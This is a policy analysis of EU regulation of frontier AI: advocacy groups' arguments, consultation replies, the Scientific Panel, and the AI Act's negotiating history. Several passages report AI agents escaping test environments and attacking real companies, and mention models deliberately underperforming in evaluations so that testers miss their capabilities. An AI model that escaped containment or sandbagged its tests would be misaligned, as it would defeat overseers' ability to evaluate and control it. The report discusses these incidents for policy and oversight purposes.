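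Advocates of AI safety can argue that their case fits the precautionary principle, because the possible harm is grave and permanent and the science may not be settled until it is too late to act. WeMove Europe takes a strong form of precaution, asking the EU to stop the development of systems with dangerous capabilities "until their safety can be guaranteed". The Code of Practice also recognises the principle for systemic risks that nobody can yet assess fully because the data are missing or poor.

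Whether the risk is more than hypothetical depends on which risk one means. In November 2025 Shrishak and Birhane objected to "policymaking by speculation", and they could fairly say then that much of the talk came from technology executives. Part of their objection is now out of date, because in 2026 AI agents escaped from tests and attacked real companies. The case that AI could cause human extinction still relies on extrapolating from such events to systems that do not exist yet. The precautionary principle, as the EU's courts understand it, therefore gives good support to mandatory testing and incident reports, and some support to holding back a particular model that has shown dangerous behaviour. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be harder to justify as proportionate, because the EU would also have to weigh the benefits people might lose. Amodei, for example, believes that AI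 could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

The principle is also less useful to campaigners than its reputation suggests, because it rarely lets anyone force the Commission to propose a law. It mainly protects authorities that have already decided to act, by making their measures easier to defend in court.

People who find these arguments too speculative often point to the probability estimates. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone in the next decade at more than 10%, and later said that he meant a future superintelligence and considered the risk from current models low. Iniciativa CpC does not treat the figure as scientific, but argues that no aircraft would take off if its engineer gave such odds of killing everyone on board. The comparison makes the estimate look better founded than it is, because aircraft engineers calculate failure rates from tests and millions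 of flights, while there is no record of how superintelligences behave.

The estimated benefit of a law depends heavily on the guessed chance of extinction. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants. Suppose a new law would remove one hundredth of the risk. If the chance of extinction is 10%, the law saves 450,000 lives in the EU on average (450 million × 0.1 × 0.01). If the chance is 0.01%, it saves 450. Saving 450,000 lives would justify a very expensive law, but saving 450 would not. The one-hundredth reduction is also a guess.

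Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that it is a mistake to imagine AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully companies train and test their models and on whether anyone makes them hold a model back. This is right, and it explains why a single probability can mislead, but it doesn't help a legislator decide how much a given rule is worth. For modest measures, the legislator may not need to know, since testing for dangerous cyber capabilities is worthwhile even to someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy. The more burdensome a measure is, the more its justification depends on the disputed probability of disaster.

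### The size of the European market

Advocates also have to explain why Europe should act when it builds few of the models in question. In the notice for its petition to the European Parliament, Iniciativa CpC argues that the United States and China each treat AI as a contest with the other, so neither will slow down alone, while the EU stands outside that contest. The EU also has a single market that, in CpC's words (translated), "no global company can ignore in the long run", and the AI Act applies to every provider that sells there. Advocates usually don't add that companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to make a separate product for each region. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, and the EU's data protection law is a familiar example.

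MEPs gave a mixed response in September 2026 after von der Leyen adopted the phrase "pace the frontier" in a speech. Sceptics noted that most leading AI developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). The Swedish centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari made a similar point in October, saying that if Europeans want to shape the global rules, "we must also lead in developing AI". She said the Greens and Socialists who wanted stricter rules lived on a "different planet", because companies in the United States and China were already ahead of Europe's. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, answered that AI agents were escaping from their test environments and becoming better hackers.

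Lagodinsky's answer supports stronger safeguards but does not show that Europe can impose them. The direct reply to the sceptics is that the EU's power comes from its customers, but the EU can use that power to set conditions of sale more easily than to control work inside a laboratory in California. The OpenAI agents misbehaved during a test, and a company can use a model internally to speed up its own research without selling it in Europe. American authorities can send inspectors and order a company to stop, whereas the EU's strongest measure, closing its market, would not stop the research.

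Companies can also withhold their products from the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next Llama model able to handle images and sound there, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The EU's leverage over a company depends on how much its rules cost the company compared with what the company earns in the EU. Testing, documentation and incident reporting cost little for a firm that spends billions on computing. A pause in training would cost it much more, because it would lose ground to rivals in every market, and it might be better off leaving the EU. Market size is therefore a good argument for the enforcement that The Future Society and Pour Demain want, but a poor one for the halt that PauseAI wants.

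Governments can also cut off access. In June 2026 the US administration restricted the use of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by people outside the United States. The French council described this as a "kill switch" that was no longer hypothetical, and called for European computing power and European models. The episode weakens the market argument, and European moderation cannot fix that, because the US government made the decision that cut Europeans off. Losing access would do more harm if Europe followed von der Leyen's advice to profit from frontier technology without developing it. *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) describes this advice as a major shift from her position a year earlier.

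Withholding a model from Europe has a further drawback for people worried about extinction. The model would still exist elsewhere, and an agent that escapes from an American data centre can attack European computers. Europeans would therefore still face much of the risk, without access to the product.

China is a related difficulty. Soares and Jahangir report that some American officials and company heads oppose a slowdown because they expect China to benefit, and no Chinese company has signed the Code of Practice. Several MEPs conclude that Europe needs diplomacy as well as market power. Lagodinsky proposed a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would include both the United States and China, and the Irish MEP Michael McNamara said that Europe had to talk to people it disagreed with. Amodei also wants governments to try this, but warns that it would be hard to verify whether each side was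 keeping its promises.

### Do strict rules help or hurt European companies?

The last of the five arguments appeals to people who care more about the economy than about catastrophe. A few large developers make the most capable models, and many European firms build products on them without being able to look inside. If a model leaks data or is easy to hijack, these firms and their customers suffer for a fault that only the developer could have found. It makes sense to put the heaviest duties on the developer, who can meet them once for everybody. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain claimed in their November 2026 open letter to the European Council that the letter's measures "would benefit European companies", in the words of Uuk's summary. Two MEPs, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined the appeal.

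Many European companies have told the EU the opposite. In 2023, business leaders warned in an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, also addressed to the Parliament and governments, that the draft AI Act would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". They objected especially to heavy rules for foundation models (roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models) regardless of how they were used. In July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies asked for a two-year pause, or "clock-stop", on parts of the Act, including some duties for general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. According to a question in the European Parliament, *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), even Mazzini,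 who led the drafting of the Commission's proposal, thought the bar might be too high and feared that legal uncertainty would paralyse European firms and help the American giants.

These complaints deserve weight because the companies that the rules are supposed to protect are among those making them. But they treat different kinds of rule as if they were one. A firm that sells recruitment software must itself comply with the high-risk rules, which the EU has since postponed. The duties on models with systemic risk apply to a handful of companies, most of them American, and affect European customers only indirectly, through higher prices or later releases. The obvious exception is Mistral, a European developer that competes with the American laboratories and may have to meet the same duties with far less money.

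Raluca Csernatoni's *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025) gives a broader reply to the claim that regulation slows growth. It argues that Europe needs more investment and its own digital infrastructure, and that deregulation puts its credibility as a setter of norms at risk. Few developers have spent enough on training to face the strictest rules, so relaxing those rules would not by itself give Europe a frontier laboratory. Neither side has produced a good estimate of what the model rules cost European firms or how much harm they prevent, so the argument from European interest, though plausible, is unproven.

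### Extinction and present harms

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from civil and human rights groups. They fear that talk of extinction draws attention and staff away from people AI already harms, such as job applicants rejected by biased software.

The third draft of the Code of Practice, in March 2025, downgraded risks to fundamental rights. Supporters argued that the change would let companies comply with safety frameworks they already used. In a joint letter published by the digital rights group CDT (2025), civil society organisations replied that all but one of the frameworks cited in support of the draft failed to deal seriously with human rights and child sexual abuse content, and that many, including Meta's and Google's, left out bias and discrimination. Discrimination is still not among the four risks that signatories of the final Code must always assess.

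Attention to catastrophe explains only part of this, since companies had their own reasons to prefer a short list. But the two causes do compete for space on the list of mandatory risks and for the AI Office's budget, because both are limited.

On other points they mostly want the same thing. In July 2025, 52 signatories, including the digital rights network EDRi, asked the Commission to concentrate on fully implementing and properly enforcing the AI Act instead of reopening it (EDRi's *Open letter* (2025)). The Future Society and its partners also ask for full enforcement. The Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants AI companies to be held responsible for damage, as the maker of an exploding phone charger would be. That rule would help victims of discrimination as well as victims of an escaped AI agent. WeMove Europe's petition calls for stronger data protection and a pause on dangerous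 AI in the same sentence. A regulator that can demand a company's documents can use that power against either kind of harm, if it has the staff.

### When groups say "extinction" and when they say "systemic risk"

ControlAI describes the same danger differently in different documents. Its *Campaign Statement* for German lawmakers warns of "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The statement calls protecting Germans a national security priority but also says that Canada should negotiate a ban, so the group has probably adapted one text for several countries. In Britain, ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Its title refers to security, not extinction. An amendment to a cybersecurity bill, which a member of ControlAI's coalition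 submitted, describes superintelligent systems as able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to Andrea Miotti's impact report.

The groups closest to the EU institutions go further in this direction. Uuk's summary of the letter to the European Council uses the phrases "systemic risk", "dangerous cyberattack capabilities" and "loss-of-control incidents", and does not mention extinction. The Centre for Future Generations writes about "preparedness". The rights organisations behind Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which went to MEPs and governments before the 2026 negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, use their own terms.

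| Text | Readers | Words for what is at stake | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, campaign statement | German lawmakers | "Extinction risk", "national security" | International ban on superintelligence |
| Bill drafted by ControlAI, in Pinsent Masons | UK Parliament | "Security" | Ban in national law |
| Open letter, in Uuk | European Council | "Systemic risk", cyberattacks, loss of control | Full enforcement of the AI Act |
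| Centre for Future Generations, policy options | European policymakers | "Preparedness", jailbreaks and misuse | Computing power, cyber defence, research |
| WeMove Europe, petition | EU institutions and the public | "Livelihoods and safety" | Temporary pause |
| Amnesty International, open letter | MEPs and governments | "Fundamental rights", "consumer protection" | Keep the AI Act's protections |

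Groups tend to choose their words to suit what they are asking for. A group that wants a ban has to explain why an ordinary safety rule would not be enough, so it cites the risk of extinction. A group that wants the Commission to use its existing powers does better with "systemic risk", the term used in the Act. Officials then know which articles apply and which unit is responsible, and do not have to take a position on whether AI could cause human extinction.

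The term "systemic risk" is convenient, but it also covers harms far short of catastrophe, so a reader may never learn that a paper using it is concerned with extinction. The term ties the discussion to models that the Act covers, which makes it awkward for proposals about research that never leads to a product.

The evidence for the cybersecurity argument is recent and easy to understand, and every government already has people working on cybersecurity. But the argument suggests that better defences can solve the problem. A ministry could patch its servers, as it should, and consider the matter closed while the models keep improving. Security arguments can also lead governments to keep powerful models from foreigners, the outcome the French council fears for Europe.

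"Extinction" is the most honest word for groups that worry mainly about it, and it is easy to remember. But using it makes it easier for opponents to call the claim unscientific, and gives critics who care about present harms a reason to stay away.

"Loss of control" may be the most useful compromise. Russell used the term with MEPs, and it appears in the Code of Practice. In August 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, spoke publicly of humans losing control of AI (The Express Tribune, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*, 2026). Part of the term's appeal is that it is broad enough for two people to agree that the EU must prevent loss of control while picturing very different events.

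## How the groups reach EU decision-makers

Advocacy groups approach EU decision-makers through official procedures, such as consultations and expert bodies, and through public pressure, such as open letters and petitions. Which route a group chooses depends mostly on what it wants. Anyone who wants to change a paragraph of a draft regulation can write to the Commission, but a group campaigning for a pause needs politicians willing to propose one.

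### Replies to Commission consultations

When the Commission drafts detailed rules, it often publishes the draft and invites anyone to comment, which suits groups with policy staff. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) commented this way on the EU's plans for open-source technology. Its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* argues that open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, need their own rules. Developers cannot recall these models after release, and users can easily remove their safety guardrails.

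In 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied to two drafts on how the AI Office should run enforcement proceedings. The draft on general-purpose models was open for comment from 12 March to 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It is an implementing regulation, a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers granted by an existing law. The Parliament does not vote on it, so a written reply is one of the few ways to influence the text.

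The AI Act lets the Commission test models through an API (a connection for sending prompts and reading answers) and through "further appropriate technical means". The draft specified that those means include the model's weights (its trained parameters), the computers that run it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission could also make a provider switch off any logging that would let the provider follow the tests.

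FLI supported both powers. A model may deliberately do badly in a test, and testers who see only its answers may not notice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, acknowledged this weakness in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, as Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, points out. Risto Uuk, FLI's head of European policy and research, then made seven requests:

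| Subject | The Commission's draft | What FLI asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of outside experts | The Commission takes into account shared ownership, staff and contracts over the past 12 months | No current ties to any provider; public declarations of interests; a 12-month wait before joining a provider |
| Interim measures | Available before proceedings open | Available during proceedings too, and explicitly for models already on the market |
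| Complainants | No specific protection of their identity | Confidentiality by default |
| Periodic penalty payments | No grounds, procedure or maximum | Rules on all three |
| Openness | Nothing on publishing results | Published summaries; a way for civil society to submit evidence |
| Length of evaluations | For the Commission to decide case by case | Enough time for the model's complexity and risk, with extensions |
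| Versions of the model | No mention of versions without safeguards | Tests with and without safeguards |

The request about versions matters for catastrophic risk because a test of the finished product shows how well its safeguards work but can miss what the model can do once someone removes them.

FLI was more lenient on the independence of experts than the table suggests. Its proposal would let people move straight from an AI company to evaluating models for the Commission until 2 August 2028, because so few others have the skills. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would disqualify them. The exemption is sensible, but it means that former employees of AI companies could carry out the first evaluations, which are likely to set precedents.

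The request about complainants concerns companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies may depend on the model's provider to survive, and they risk higher prices or worse access if the provider learns they complained.

In a reply of 19 November, Uuk and Eliška Andrš of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) addressed a separate draft on AI systems. They asked for protection for third parties who give the Commission information and for equal treatment of the parties on procedural time limits. They welcomed the safeguards on access to the case file. The request about third parties resembles the April request about complainants, so FLI evidently thought the Commission still had work to do on this issue.

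The Commission does not have to follow this advice. When the final text matches a group's request, the group may not be the reason, because several others may have asked for the same thing. Still, a good reply takes only staff time, and a ready-made clause may help the official who has to finish the draft.

### Meetings, amendments and parliamentary questions

Meetings suit groups that have a detailed request or a case that is hard to make in a form. The Future Society holds roundtables with officials, while ControlAI briefs legislators one at a time. If a law is open for amendment, a group can also suggest wording to an MEP. The MEP submits the amendment under their own name, so the published version does not show who wrote it.

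During the negotiations on the AI Act, the Future of Life Institute (FLI, 2023) asked for a new EU agency, an "AI Office", that would consult civil society when it discussed planned releases with AI companies. The final Act created an AI Office with some of the functions FLI had requested, but made it part of the Commission rather than an independent agency. Other organisations also wanted a central body, so it is hard to say how much credit FLI deserves.

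When no law is open for amendment, MEPs can still put written questions to the Commission. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish conservative, asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen replied for the Commission that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In September, the Greek socialist Sakis Arnaoutoglou asked who would apply the brakes if AI began to develop the next generation of AI, according to *Αρναούτογλου προς Κομισιόν* (2026) on the Greek news site iefimerida.

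Müller's question was the more useful of the two for holding the Commission to account, because MEPs and campaigners can check a staff number again a year later. A broad question such as Arnaoutoglou's allows a broad answer, but it can still be worthwhile for a group to suggest one because the Commission has to take a position in writing.

### The Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel

The AI Act set up two bodies through which outsiders advise the European Commission. The Advisory Forum represents interested parties, such as companies and civil society groups, and covers the whole Act. The Scientific Panel consists of individual experts and focuses on general-purpose models. The Commission announced the members of both on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

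| | Advisory Forum | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 174, from more than 700 applications | 60 |
| Who chooses them | The Commission | The Commission, after an open call |
| Balance | Commercial and non-commercial interests; small and large companies | Gender; at most three nationals of any country; at least four-fifths from the EU or the wider European Economic Area |
| Term | Two years, renewable once | Two years, renewable |
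| Main work | Opinions and recommendations on request; advice on standards | Advice on risks, evaluation methods and which models to classify as posing systemic risk |

The Forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. Five organisations have permanent seats: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and three European standards bodies. The Commission must consult the Forum when it requests technical standards under the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). This consultation may be the Forum's most practical power, because companies can use standards to show that they comply with the Act.

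The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has a member on the Forum, criticises its timing and balance. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) reports that the Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members. The Forum therefore missed the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus and the drafting of several guidelines. Only 36 of the 174 members, about a fifth, represent organisations registered as non-profits. The others include universities as well as businesses, but ECNL worries that the Forum could become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses".

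The members chose more balanced leadership. On 16 November they elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the digital rights group CDT Europe, represents the non-commercial side, and Catarina Santos Nunes, of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, represents the commercial side. The AI Office asked members to discuss AI companions or AI agents as possible subjects for advice. Of the two, agents are closer to the concerns of the groups worried about loss of control.

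Those groups are likely to care more about the Scientific Panel. While they serve, its members cannot work for or have a contract with a provider of general-purpose models, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. They serve in a personal capacity, and most are academics. On the European Commission's list, 49 of the 60 members are citizens of EU countries, Norway or Iceland, one more than the minimum.

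The AI Act's scientific panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. If at least a third of its members agree, it can also propose that the Commission demand information from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. After a special meeting on 9 October about AI models escaping control, panel members supplied questions for the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

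### Expertise, influence or both

The panel's members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He was the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and earlier managed research programmes at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Moës is an economist who led European work at The Future Society, which lobbies the Commission to enforce the Act strictly, and later became the group's executive director.

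Other members have links to this network. Charlotte Stix studies loss of control at Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave chose to fund SaferAI as a grantmaker. According to the University of Cambridge, the panel includes three current and two former members of the Leverhulme Centre. The Commission also appointed Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, to advise on enforcement. Weeks later, in July, he signed an open letter urging the Commission to make full use of its enforcement powers.

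A critic could fairly say that the panel gives these groups influence. Its independence rules exclude people who work for AI companies but not people who work for groups that campaign about those companies. FLI's proposals for outside evaluators also cover only ties to providers. Someone who has spent years arguing that AI could escape human control may weigh ambiguous evidence differently from a colleague who has not. The panel's leaders also represent it before the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, which helps them shape the questions officials ask.

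There is still a good case for the appointments. Few people know how to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, and many of them learned to do it at AI companies or at organisations worried about catastrophe. Excluding both groups would leave the AI Office with far fewer experts. The panel's members chose their own leaders, and they include specialists in law, medicine, misinformation and other subjects with no obvious connection to existential risk. The panel's special meeting on loss of control followed real incidents, so nobody needed to lobby for the topic to be discussed.

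The appointments therefore give the panel expertise and the groups influence, as is usual with expert appointments. A panel member who campaigns for enforcement has a conflict of interest because their reputation and cause are at stake, whereas the conflict for a member paid by OpenAI would be financial. The most useful protection would be for the panel to publish its advice with reasons and dissenting views, so that outsiders could judge whether the evidence supports the advice.

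### Websites and newsletters

FLI also reaches officials, companies and journalists by explaining the law to them. Its website artificialintelligenceact.eu covers subjects including the two advisory bodies, whistleblowing and the duties of staffing agencies. Uuk, who writes FLI's replies to consultations, also writes its newsletter on the Act. A November issue covered meetings of the Forum and the AI Board, and a consultation on assessing effects on fundamental rights. It also summarised the open letter to the European Council from three groups, including The Future Society, which FLI helps to fund.

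The summaries in FLI's newsletter are mostly factual, and people who disagree with FLI can use them too. FLI influences readers mainly by choosing what to cover. Readers who follow the Act through the newsletter see incidents with AI agents and calls for enforcement reported alongside routine meetings, and may come to see them as part of the same subject. The newsletter also earns trust that can help FLI when it sends its own requests to the Commission.

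CeSIA's newsletter is more openly argumentative. *Attachez vos ceintures* (fasten your seatbelts) opens by implicitly comparing AI with large aircraft, for which the EU has a 1,389-page safety standard. Under that standard, any failure that could destroy the plane must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour.

### Open letters

Open letters can show decision-makers that a request has support beyond the group that drafted it. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, signed CeSIA's Global Call for AI Red Lines (*Individual Signatories*). His signature gives the call some weight in the Parliament, and other campaigners can see that he might be willing to meet them.

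The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to the European Council in November 2026. They were joined by MEPs Reinier van Lanschot, of the pan-European party Volt, and Lukas Sieper, of Germany's small Party of Progress, and by researchers including Stuart Russell. The groups wrote that there had been, in Uuk's words, a "seismic shift" in systemic risk that year. They pointed to the cyberattack capabilities of models such as Mythos and to attacks on European computer systems by AI that had escaped control.

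They asked the leaders for full enforcement of the AI Act and the Code of Practice, the means to verify what providers report, and support for Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board.

The European Council could act only indirectly on the demand about enforcement, because it has no role in investigating companies. But its members can provide money and staff, and the Commission would welcome their support if it had to fine an American company. An earlier letter went directly to Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen. Researchers and civil society representatives sent it in July, shortly before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for models, and several MEPs signed it, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia.

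No public reply from the European Council to the November letter was known by early December. The Commission had already begun to do part of what the groups wanted by sending its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the EU had also supported a plan for an international body to oversee AI safety, which Finland and Norway lead and 20 more countries have signed. The plan is close to the proposed Technology Stability Board, but supporting one does not commit the EU to the other. The request for a capacity to verify companies' claims is probably the most useful of the three, because the Commission needs reliable facts before it can fine anyone.

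The same leaders had received very different advice a few weeks earlier. On 15 October, 59 people from business, science and technology published The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026). The first of its five priorities is "Simplification over Suffocation". It also calls for more investment and sets the negotiations on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034 as a firm deadline. Simplification could in principle leave the rules for the most capable models unchanged, but a leader who reads both letters still has to decide whether new money should go first to building AI or to supervising it.

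The chief executives' letter of July 2025 asked for a two-year delay. Agence Europe reported that the Commission was not considering a general grace period at the time. The EU later postponed only the high-risk rules, citing late standards, so the letter may have made a delay easier to propose without causing it.

### Petitions and protests

Petitions reach politicians who might never read a reply to a consultation, but their legal weight varies. The Parliament's petitions committee considers formal petitions, such as the one from Iniciativa CpC, if they meet certain conditions. If a European citizens' initiative gathers a million signatures from at least seven countries, the Commission must respond. WeMove Europe's petition of August 2026 is a campaign on the group's own website, not a formal petition or a citizens' initiative, so the EU institutions can ignore it.

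WeMove, which ran the campaign in partnership with PauseAI, asks the EU to lead efforts towards a temporary pause on developing dangerous AI. The pause would last until companies could prove to independent evaluators that their systems were safe. The petition has six demands:

- proof that the most powerful systems are safe by design before companies build or release them;
- a halt to systems that show dangerous capabilities, until companies can guarantee their safety;
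- openness about how companies build and test their systems, and legal responsibility for harm;
- human control over important decisions and dangerous actions;
- AI developed as a common good and not for investors' profit;
- a global oversight committee that would work on a temporary pause until countries draft a treaty.

Some of these demands are much easier to turn into law than others. MEPs could write a rule on liability or on publishing test results, and parts of the AI Act already require documentation and human oversight. The demand for "AI as a common good" includes no specific change to the law. An oversight committee depends on other governments, including the American and Chinese ones, so the EU can only propose it.

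To support the petition, WeMove Europe cites news that Meta's AI hacked a real company, which it calls the third such incident in a few weeks. Its claim that "nobody is checking their work" before release is overstated, because outside organisations test some models in advance, though often with too little time and access.

WeMove says its community has more than 700,000 people. That figure covers all its campaigns, not just signatures on this petition, so it isn't evidence of support for a pause. WeMove may pass signatories' names and countries to the institutions it is petitioning. It also invites signatories to receive emails about other campaigns, so it can use the petition to recruit supporters however the EU responds.

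PauseAI also uses protests, which take more effort to join than giving a signature. Protests can attract journalists and show that some voters care, but they are a poor way to explain how an evaluation should work. They are therefore most useful to groups that want a large, simple change, such as a pause.

### Access compared with industry

The Commission publishes its leading officials' meetings with lobbyists, and MEPs must publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists about parliamentary business. Google and Microsoft lobby on many subjects besides AI, so comparing their total Commission meetings with The Future Society's few recorded ones would be misleading. A fair comparison would have to sort the meetings by subject, which is difficult when an entry lists only "digital policy".

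Even a well-sorted count would miss emails, chance conversations at conferences and most meetings with junior officials, because the lists don't include them. A company can also attend once under its own name and again through a trade association. Most importantly, the lists show that two people met but not whether either changed their mind, so a meeting counts the same whether the official rejects a request or adopts it.

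Other evidence suggests that industry has better access. Before the Advisory Forum existed, the Commission discussed the Digital Omnibus in "Reality Checks" with a small group of mostly industry representatives, according to ECNL's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*. Access Now, Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC and others protested in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. In April 2025, the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory had similarly accused large technology companies of using privileged access to weaken the rules in the Code of Practice, in a report cited by 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). These organisations all campaign for stronger rules, so they have reason to stress the imbalance, but the make-up of the Forum and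 the large gap in lobbying budgets also suggest that industry has an advantage.

The groups worried about existential risk have better access to EU decision-makers than their budgets or meetings suggest. Much of it comes from providing technical knowledge that the AI Office needs, through the Scientific Panel and contracts such as CeSIA's work on evaluations. Their access is strongest on issues involving the most capable models. It helps them much less when heads of government make decisions about budgets and trade, where a company can offer investment and jobs.

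## How the rules for the most capable models were negotiated, 2021 to 2026

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that placed no duties on developers of general-purpose AI. The Council and the Parliament added such duties over the next three years, though a dispute in late 2023 put the whole law at risk. Since the Act came into force, companies and the US government have pressed the EU to loosen it. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses but left the duties on the most capable models almost unchanged.

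### A proposal about uses

The 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose, as the Act's high-risk rules still do. A language model that could write poems, translate contracts or rank job applicants had no single purpose, so its developer would have had no duties. A small company that turned the model into recruitment software would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements itself, even though it couldn't see how the model worked. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compare later attempts to cover such systems to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

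The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began lobbying before the Act was drafted, commenting on the Commission's initial white paper, according to its page on the Act. It responded to the proposal itself with the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August 2021. In the paper, FLI asked the EU to account for the "full (and future) risks of AI", according to a summary, *Literature note on Future of Life*. FLI gave the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that often linked Muslims to violence.

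The same month, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk welcomed the proposal in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, now chairs the Scientific Panel.

### From exemption to regulation

Late in 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's presidency, proposed the Council's first text on general-purpose AI. Its Article 52a would have confirmed that a developer did not come under the Act merely by selling a general-purpose system. Anyone who gave the system a high-risk purpose would have counted as its provider and taken on the provider's duties. OpenAI, for example, could have supplied one model to hundreds of businesses and left each of them to meet the requirements.

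FLI responded by drafting its own articles. They appeared in March 2022 in the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) and again in May, with a longer explanation, in the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). The developer of a general-purpose system would have to:

- make it accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks, and meet the other high-risk requirements as far as possible;
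- assess how people might foreseeably misuse it;
- give users and other companies information about its safety;
- keep checking for new risks;
- register it in an EU database;
- have an outside body assess its quality management and technical documentation before release.

FLI took part of its reasoning from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. ALLAI had warned that exempting developers would leave small European firms with a burden they might be unable to carry. FLI added that one flaw in a widely used model could affect hundreds of products. The May paper does not mention human extinction or loss of control.

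Axel Voss, the German conservative MEP, had already suggested a version of FLI's definition in a draft opinion for the Parliament's legal affairs committee. Several governments had commented on the Slovenian article, and France, which took over the Council presidency in January 2022, was reviewing their comments.

On 6 December 2022, the Council agreed a position that reversed the Slovenian approach. It made developers responsible for general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes, and it required them to check their own compliance. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, objected to this self-checking and pointed out that a developer could escape the duties by declaring that nobody should use its system for a high-risk purpose. They also wanted the duties in the Act itself, because leaving them to later implementing acts would cause further delay.

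### ChatGPT and the Parliament's position

OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council agreed its position. The public reaction pushed the debate "into higher gear", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two MEPs in charge of the bill, proposed to classify as high-risk any AI that could write complex texts without human oversight. Voss, who a year earlier had wanted to cover general-purpose systems, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all".

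In June the Parliament adopted a different solution. Article 28b of its text applied to "foundation models" (large models that other companies adapt to many tasks), whatever their eventual use. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

People worried about catastrophe were joined in calling for such rules by researchers who study discrimination and corporate power. The AI Now Institute and other researchers in this second group published a brief arguing that the Act must not exempt general-purpose AI, and more than 50 organisations and individuals signed it. The signatories approved of the Council's broad definition and warned against a law that covered only chatbots.

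Large technology companies lobbied in the opposite direction. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes a "fierce" campaign against including general-purpose AI in the AI Act at all. The technology sector's declared EU lobbying budgets rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. In 2023, 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with corporate interests, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in one day.

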